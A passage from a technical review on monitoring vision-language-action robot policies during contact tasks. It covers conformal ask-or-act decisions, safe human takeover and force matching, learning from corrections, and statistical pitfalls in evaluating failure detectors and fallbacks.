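The difference in recovery time could be due to chance (p = 0.056). Even so, the robot explored more with fewer interruptions, and people found the work easier. Participants said alerts helped most when they were focused on the other task.

The robot was navigating, not handling parts, and most participants were novices. One of the fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds, but a robot searching normally for a socket's holes could also trigger it. For a plug, a team could count help as useful if the plug goes in further without exceeding the force limit. The team would then have to record what happened after each request, including the false alarms that take up the operator's time.

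### Asking a question or asking for a correction

The operator can resolve some problems by answering a question, such as which of two sockets to use when the instruction doesn't say. For other problems, such as when the robot can't align the plug, someone has to guide the arm. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting a physical correction.

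The policy first samples ten possible action sequences. A world model predicts what each would look like, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words. It then gives a probability to each distinct outcome and to the option "none of the above". One of the paper's illustrations uses a block and a base with several holes. The last column assumes a cut-off of 0.2:

| Instruction | Insertion fails | Back left hole | Back right hole | None of these | Response |
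|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left corner | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Act |
| The side of my dominant hand | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask which hole |
| Front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Request a correction |

Every option at or above the cut-off goes into a set. The robot acts if the set contains a single action and asks a question if it contains more than one option. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements.

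Conformal calibration sets the cut-off. In 80 recorded tasks, Yuan and colleagues marked every correct option each time the system had to choose, then took the lowest probability that any correct option received during each task. For a coverage target of 85%, the cut-off is the 12th lowest of these 80 values. Using the lowest value from the whole task accounts for later choices depending on earlier ones.

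Vision-language models are often overconfident, which would make these sets less useful. The researchers therefore prompt the model to list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and evaluate the options separately under each. If all ten samples put the block in the right-hand hole but the model estimates a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, most of that 10% goes to "none of the above". The model could have left this possibility out of account if asked directly.

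On a real arm, the system placed a cup in one of two bins and inserted a block into one of two holes. Each figure comes from 20 trials:

| Success rate | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Model chooses, no calibration | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
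| After learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points in both tasks, but that is only three more successes out of 20 in each. In the block task, people intervened in 5% of steps, compared with 6% with the human-gated method and 26% with EnsembleDAgger. This count treats each question as one step, however long the answer takes.

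The calibration assumes that the world model predicts correctly and the descriptions are complete. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower coverage on the block task to the difficulty of simulating precise contact. If the world model predicts a clean insertion when the plug will actually jam, the set can contain the wrong action with high confidence. The system also makes only two or three choices per task, so it can choose a socket but can't react to a jam between choices.

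Under the rule for mixed sets, the robot asks a question when a set contains one action and "none of the above", but the uncertainty may be about the robot's ability rather than the instruction. A contact system should instead treat that combination as a reason not to start the insertion.

### When the operator is busy

An operator may be responsible for several robots. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research fleet in which two people supervised twelve robots during training. A floor operator watched the robots, triggered takeovers and reset the scenes. A trained teleoperator made the corrections from a remote station. The teleoperator therefore did not have to walk between robots, and the floor operator saw which failures kept recurring.

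When one teleoperator serves several robots, their requests for help can overlap. If each of twelve robots independently needs help 5% of the time, at least two need it at once about 12% of the time. At 10%, this rises to 34%. A robot in contact must therefore be able to wait without pressing on the part, and the teleoperator should help robots whose parts are at risk before those that need only a simple answer.

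### Taking over during contact

A sudden takeover can cause the force peak that the alarm was supposed to prevent. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, point out that the force jumps if the person doesn't immediately reproduce the force the robot was applying. Delays in the policy, delays in the person's response, and the short time people need to get used to the controls all add to the disturbance.

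The procedure below combines their observations and parts of HELP with the controller behaviour described earlier. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so a team should first try it with cheap parts.

1. **Make the arm stable.** The robot stops advancing, lowers its stiffness and relieves excess force. It also deletes the rest of the current action chunk, as HELP does when a takeover signal arrives, so that old commands can't run later.
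2. **Show the contact.** The operator sees the live video, the force and torque with their limits, the insertion depth and the last few seconds before the alarm.
3. **Match the pose.** The software treats the current position of the operator's hand as zero and sends only the movements that follow. If the hand controller were 30 mm away from the matching position and the arm tried to follow it, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m could add 30 N.
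4. **Match the force.** The new controller starts with a target that produces the same force as before.
5. **Confirm who is in control.** The operator accepts control with a deliberate action, and the screen and the robot both show the change. From then on, the arm rejects commands from the policy.

For the fourth step, the starting target is

target = current position + current force/new stiffness

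Suppose the softened arm presses with 4 N at a stiffness of 200 N/m, so its target is 20 mm beyond the plug. If the operator's controller uses a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and keeps that target, the force jumps to 20 N. Moving the target to 4 mm beyond the plug keeps the force at 4 N.

Handing control to a person is easier when the policy and the operator share a command interface. In *LocoPilot* (2026), a system for robots with a mobile base and an arm, the policy sends the same kinds of commands as the operator at the same rate, and nothing below that interface changes. A single switch can then select whose commands reach the arm. HELP adds a useful check that the operator's control stream is active before it gives the person control. If the stream later stops, the arm should hold a compliant position and not return to the policy.

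Network delay limits what a remote operator can do safely. Suppose the image takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the person reacts in 0.3 seconds and the command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the robot. With a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m and a speed of 5 mm a second, the force grows by 25 N in that half second. The local force limit must therefore stay active while a person controls the arm, and the arm should move more slowly when the delay increases.

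### Correcting without a full takeover

A person standing next to the robot can correct it while the policy keeps running. In CR-DAgger, a system by Xu, Hou and colleagues, the person holds a handle mounted near the tool and pushes the arm in the right direction. A compliant controller with a stiffness of about 1,000 N/m combines this push with the policy's command, so a push of 5 N shifts the arm by roughly 5 mm. The person can feel the motion the policy is commanding, and letting go ends the correction smoothly.

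Letting the policy keep moving the arm while a person takes over works only if that movement is safe enough to continue. If a plug has jammed and the policy keeps pushing, the person has to push against the arm, so a full stop is better. Someone holding the arm's handle is also within its reach, so the limits for contact with people apply.

Remote operators can share control by blending their commands with the policy's. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three blending methods with 14 people. On real hardware, the success rate reached 77.4% with blending, compared with 34.5% when people controlled the robot alone and 8.3% when the policy did. People intervened only 45% of the time, and their workload scores fell by 28.2%.

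Blending the operator's and the policy's commands can fail when both have a good plan but the plans differ. If the operator slides the plug 1 mm to the left and the policy slides it 1 mm to the right, an equal blend doesn't move it. During a search for the holes, either the operator or the policy should have full control of the sideways movement.

### Giving control back

AIM returns control when the policy's proposed action is close enough to the expert's:

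‖policy action − expert action‖² ≤ ε

The policy must keep proposing actions in the background for this comparison. AIM sets ε to the average squared difference between the policy's and the expert's actions over all recorded expert steps. This is too crude for contact, because searching for the holes needs far more precision than the approach. A team should set a separate ε for each contact regime and require agreement over several consecutive actions, because a single match may be luck.

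Agreement about movement is only one condition for the policy to resume. The force should also be low and steady, the monitor's score should be back below its threshold, and the operator should confirm that the part is undamaged. The policy must start from a new observation. The safest place to return control is in free space just outside the socket, where a small mistake causes no force.

The policy also needs a description of what remains to be done. *I See What You Want* (2026) presents a model that infers both the current action and the overall task from the operator's camera images. When control returns to the VLA, the inferred task becomes its instruction. This saves the operator from typing, but a wrong inference would make the robot do a different task. Since VLAs often act even on meaningless instructions, the operator should approve the inferred task before the arm moves.

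### Turning corrections into training data

When a person corrects the robot by pushing its arm, CR-DAgger records the policy's original command, the person's correction and the contact force, along with a button press that marks when each correction starts and ends. The arm's position alone isn't enough to learn from the correction, because the same command would have a different result without the person's push.

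A small additional network learns from these recordings and adjusts the original policy's commands 50 times a second. It outputs a change in position and the force expected on the arm. With about 50 correction episodes, CR-DAgger raised the success rate by more than 50% on two tasks, flipping books upright on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys.

If this network were trained only on corrected moments, it would learn to always make a correction. Xu, Hou and colleagues found that such a network can behave badly in states where nobody had intervened, so they include uncorrected moments with a target correction of zero. They also record a few runs in which the person holds the handle throughout, even when no correction is necessary.

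CR-DAgger gives extra weight to the moments just after a correction starts, because they show where the policy went wrong and how to fix it. After a full takeover, those moments may also include a force jump or the operator adjusting to the controls. A team that records takeovers should check this part of each recording before giving it more weight.

Long recordings from a fleet also contain idle time and mistakes. HELP uses a model to divide the robots' own runs into progress, idleness, steps that lead to failure, and recoveries. It keeps the useful segments and adds the human corrections. This improved the success rate by 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the same amount of human recovery data alone.

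If people record corrections only after an alarm, the policy can learn only from failures that the monitor detects. Suppose the monitor detects 80 of 100 jams, and retraining on those corrections prevents half of the jams it would detect but none of those it would miss. That leaves 40 jams that it detects and 20 that it misses, so its detection rate falls from 80% to 67% even though the monitor hasn't changed.

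People also need to review a random sample of runs without alarms to find failures the monitor missed. If they review 5% of the runs without alarms, each reviewed run should count 20 times when the team estimates how often the monitor misses a failure. The missed jams should go into the training data for both the policy and the monitor. After retraining, the team has to recalibrate the alarm threshold.

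## Testing the complete system

A monitor can have a high AUROC without detecting anything that goes wrong during a run. Suppose a robot makes 100 insertions into a loose socket and 100 into a tight one, and a "monitor" scores each run only by its socket:

| Socket | Score | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Tight | 1 | 90 | 10 |

Pairing each of the 100 failures with each of the 100 successes gives 10,000 pairs. The failed run has the higher score in 90 × 90 = 8,100 of them, and another 1,800 are ties, which count half. The pooled AUROC, over both sockets, is therefore (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90. Within either socket every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. An alarm based on this score would catch 90% of failures and falsely flag 10% of successes, but it would do this by stopping every run with the tight socket before the arm moves.

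*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports the same effect for software agents. A score based only on task difficulty had an AUROC of 0.945 when tasks were pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that observed the current run had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75 when tasks were pooled, but at most 0.54 within tasks.

### What the LIBERO-10 evaluation rewards

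In October 2026, Keller and colleagues tested their kernel-variance scores on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10, following the protocol from the study of VFD, the score that compares two trained policies. The initial training data covered only three of the ten tasks. SmolVLA succeeded in 70–88% of runs on those three and almost always failed the other seven.

As a reference, they added a score that uses only the number of training demonstrations *n* for each task:

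score = 1/(1 + *n*)

They also tested referral, which hands the most uncertain starting positions to a stronger policy in place of a person. That policy had the same architecture but had trained on demonstrations of all ten tasks, and it succeeded in 78–81% of runs. The monitored policy succeeded in 24% at first and in about half after ten rounds of new demonstrations. A referral value of 0 means no better than referring starts at random, and 1 means as good as choosing them with hindsight:

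| Score | Correlation with task success | Referral, all tasks together | Referral, within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 by design |
| Kernel variance, vision-language part | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Kernel variance, action part | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| VFD | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The demonstration count does at least as well as every uncertainty score in the first two columns. The count would be useless on a new task or a rearranged table, so a high value in those columns mostly shows that a score can separate covered tasks from uncovered ones.

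Random variation explains much of the weakness within tasks. Keller and colleagues ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting positions per task and measured the sources of variation in outcomes. Before the new demonstrations, differences between tasks accounted for 71–76% of the variation, and repeatable differences between starting positions accounted for only 3–7%. After ten rounds, tasks accounted for 27–37% and starting positions for 20–25%. The remaining 44% came from different outcomes from the same starting position.

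No score computed before a run can rank both runs correctly if the same starting position leads to a seated plug once and a jam the next time. The best AUROC within tasks was 0.61, and VFD's was 0.55. Even when the researchers ranked starting positions by the outcome of an earlier run from each, referral reached only 0.27. The low values therefore reflect the benchmark as much as the scores.

### Controlled changes within a task

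To create differences that matter within a task, Keller and colleagues trained SmolVLA on all ten tasks and then changed its inputs deliberately. They made 17 changes to the starting observations and measured how well each score separated changed from unchanged observations of the same task. These are the AUROC values for five of the changes, including a score that reads only the affected input:

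| Change | Score for that input alone | Kernel variance, vision-language part | Kernel variance, action part | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in the instruction | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction for objects that aren't there | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

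The fourth row matters for contact because an arm 3 cm from its reported position can drive a plug into the wrong surface. One of the whole-policy scores missed this error completely, but a separate score for the robot's state detected it every time. In the last row, the instruction was familiar from another task, so only scores that combine the inputs could detect the mismatch.

The researchers also made changes during runs. All three whole-policy scores detected a push on the arm fairly well (AUROC 0.85 to 0.88) but barely detected a small bump to the main camera (0.54 to 0.58). None of the changes altered friction, clearance or stiffness.

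In a second referral test, the stronger policy had trained on many of these changes. With a blacked-out wrist camera, it succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 0% for the monitored policy. With heavily reworded instructions, it succeeded in 58%, compared with 13%. The action-part score now reached 0.46 for referral within tasks, and the other two scores reached 0.40. But when something partly hid the target, the stronger policy's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the monitored policy's, so referring those starts would have reduced overall success.

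The experiment took place entirely in simulation with one type of policy, and the stronger policy had been trained on the kinds of changes used in the test. The stronger policy also ran each task from the start, so the experiment did not test handing over control of an arm that is already pressing on a part.

### Failed runs last longer

Run length can also inflate a detection score. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), all 262 simulated failures ended at the 220-step time limit, so counting how many times the policy had planned a new chunk was enough to give an AUROC of 1.000. A simple monitor that measures how long the gripper has stayed in nearly the same place had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 over their early parts.

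*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes comparing only runs that are still in progress at the same moment. At ten seconds, for example, a team would leave out every run that had already ended. The successes that remain at later times are slow ones, so the result doesn't apply to all runs, but these are the successes a live monitor has to separate from failures.

### Fix the labels, then run the monitor silently

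Before looking at any scores, the team should write down its harm labels, including the force limits, the allowed slip, and how someone will inspect the parts for damage. Singh and colleagues got very different violation rates from the same robot behaviour by changing only the force limit, so a team that picks its limits after seeing the scores can make a poor monitor look good.

The labels must also separate harm from ordinary failure. In Lee and Har's real-robot test, a run counted as a failure if it took more than 35 planning steps or if the researchers ended it early for safety, so a harmless delay and a dangerous movement got the same label.

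Next, the team runs the monitor on the normal mix of parts, recording its alarms without acting on them. The hard force limit stays active. The team calculates the monitor's AUROC separately for each task and contact regime, and compares it with that of two trivial scores, one based on the task and one on elapsed time. If the monitor can't beat both, it isn't ready to act on its alarms.

This stage also reveals failures that the score can't detect. *RESETTLE* (2026) triggers recovery when proposed actions disagree. It describes failed runs in which contact had moved objects or blocked the arm but the proposals still agreed, so its monitor never triggered. These runs are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

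### Measure the warning before the harm

For each unsafe run, the team records the lead time between the alarm and the first breach of a force or damage limit. If the force passes its limit at 10.0 seconds and the fallback needs 0.3 seconds to relieve it, an alarm at 9.8 seconds counts as a miss because it leaves only 0.2 seconds. The team should report the share of unsafe runs with at least 0.3 seconds of warning, because the average lead time can look good even when many alarms come too late.

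In simulation, a team can also test whether any response would still have worked. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored failed runs at every planning step and tried both letting the policy continue and running a scripted recovery that paused, retracted the arm and sometimes released the object. They called a moment recoverable if its estimated chance of success was at least 50%.

Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs, 14 had a moment from which the policy could still have recovered by continuing, and 34 had one when the scripted recovery was also available. Among the runs that could recover by continuing, the last such moment came at a median of step 44 of 220. The monitor for lack of movement raised its alarms at step 133 on average. Random alarms were also late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so any timing result needs a comparison with random alarms.

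The same recovery script didn't help every policy. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable under either response. With a weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43, out of 51. A team therefore has to test its fallback with the policy it will use.

### Switch on the fallback and the takeover

To test the system with the response active, the team runs the policy with and without the safeguard from the same starting positions, in random order. The team also needs to compare the safeguard with random stops at the same frequency, since frequent stops can prevent some harm by themselves.

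Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, made this comparison. Their world action model predicts images of what each action chunk will lead to, and a small network called Safe-Guard scores the risk. If the risk is too high, the arm makes a short retreat instead. Hazards included unintended contacts and dropped objects. These are the results of 80 simulated runs per row in randomised scenes:

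| | Runs with a hazard | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 27.5% | 78.8% |
| Random stops | 25.0% | 77.5% |
| Monitor with a separate prediction model | 15.0% | 81.3% |
| Safe-Guard | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| Perfect detector | 3.8% | 85.0% |

The random stops and both monitors rejected the same share of chunks as Safe-Guard, so its advantage over them came from which chunks it rejected. Even with the perfect detector, three of the 80 runs were hazardous, so better detection alone would not have prevented every hazard.

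For a contact task, the team should count four things:

- **Remaining harm:** every run that breaks a limit, whether the policy, the fallback or a person controls the arm.
- **Needless stops:** alarms in runs that would have stayed safe. To estimate their number, the team can leave a random tenth of alarms unanswered, again under the hard force limit.
- **Operator minutes:** all the time from the request until the robot resumes, including inspection and resets. In Liu and colleagues' recovery system, two consecutive interventions on a task lead to a full human demonstration, so counting only short takeovers would understate the work.
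- **Harm caused by the intervention:** limits broken after the alarm that the policy alone would probably have kept, such as a latch torn off during the retreat.

Interventions can also make a robot fail tasks it would otherwise complete. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a general AI model supervised a robot policy and could take over. The combined system failed 11 tasks that the policy could solve alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. These failures were unfinished tasks rather than physical damage. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, so a second attempt was impossible.

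Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the benefit of correct stops with the harm of false ones. They assumed that each alarm ends the run and counted one reset as equal to ten typical successful runs. For the monitor that watched for lack of movement, stopping a failing OpenVLA-OFT run saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while a false stop wasted about 1.24, including the new attempt. One false stop therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones. In 1,000 runs, the monitor would correctly stop about 121 failures, enough to offset about nine false stops, but at its measured false-alarm rate of 7.25% it would make about 63.

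Every failure in that study was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. If each correct stop also prevented damage worth five resets, it would offset about 2.5 false stops under the same cost model. The result is a reason for caution about alarms that only save time, but it doesn't apply where failures can damage expensive parts.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the complete system finishes *n* independent runs without an unsafe contact. If the true rate of unsafe runs is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

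highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 runs this is 4.9%, so a perfect record in 60 insertions still allows about one unsafe insertion in 20. For 300 runs it is 1.0%. Each unsafe run raises the number required:

| To show that the rate is at most | No unsafe runs | One unsafe run | Two unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 runs | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
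| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The team has to choose the number of runs and the permitted number of unsafe runs before testing starts. If it starts again after every unsafe run until it gets 300 safe ones in a row, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Repeated runs with the same socket aren't fully independent either. With *m* runs per socket and a correlation *r* between their outcomes, the effective number is roughly

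effective runs = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*)

If a team does 300 runs, 20 on each socket, and none is unsafe, a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same socket reduces the effective number of runs to 103. The upper limit on the rate of unsafe runs is then 2.9% instead of 1%. The team can't estimate the correlation when every run is safe, so it should use many sockets and only a few runs on each.

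A team needs about 500 runs with the safeguard and 500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of unsafe runs from 8.6% to 4.3%, at the usual 5% significance level.

Staging hazards takes less effort when measuring detection. On a real arm, Shan and colleagues set up three hazardous situations with 20 layouts each. Two observers who didn't know whether Safe-Guard was active counted the hazards from video. They counted 43 hazards in 60 runs without Safe-Guard and 6 in 60 runs with it. There were also 3 false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles. If the runs are treated as independent, 6 in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The staged runs also can't show how often such hazards occur in normal work.

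### Repeat the tests after a change

A test result applies to the combination of policy, monitor, gripper and parts that was tested. Hardware changes matter as well as retraining the policy. New gripper pads change how far a plug slips and how stiffly the robot holds it. A different connector may need a new force limit, which would make the old harm labels wrong.

After any of these changes, the team should run the monitor silently again, recalibrate it and repeat the closed-loop test. A test of 60 runs can quickly reveal a serious problem, but it can't show that the share of unsafe runs is still below 1%.

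### What researchers have tested on real robots

Many alarms have run only in simulation or on recordings. Lee and Har, for example, scored their 50 real test runs offline from saved inputs, so no alarm affected the arm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports detection results on real and simulated tasks for another low-cost failure detector. The studies differ in how close they came to a full contact test:

| Method | Where tested | Effect of the alarm in the test | Evidence about contact |
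|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and its recalibration | Simulation | None | Task success only |
| Kernel variance | Simulation | Stronger policy takes the task from the start | Task success only |
| Abstention with force labels | Simulation | Robot declines the action | Simulated force |
| VFD and perturbed weights | Simulation and real arms | None, scored as detectors | Task success only |
| SAFE, FIPER, VLA-TuG and similar trained detectors | Simulation and real robots | None, scored as detectors | Task success only |
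| Safe-Guard | Simulation and a real arm | Retreat | Recorded events in simulation, hazards on video |
| Latent safety filter | Simulation and a real arm | Replacement action | Falls and spills |
| CoTacWAM and FAWAM | Real robots | Retry or correction | Force as input, task success as the result |
| PaCo-VLA's force limits | Simulation and a real arm | Slower motion, softer arm or pause | Force limits, but none of 90 real runs crossed one |

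People have also corrected real robots during contact, as in CR-DAgger, but they intervened when they saw a problem, not in response to an automatic alarm. None of these studies tested a contact alarm, an automatic fallback and a human takeover together on a real robot while counting how often the force exceeded its limit.
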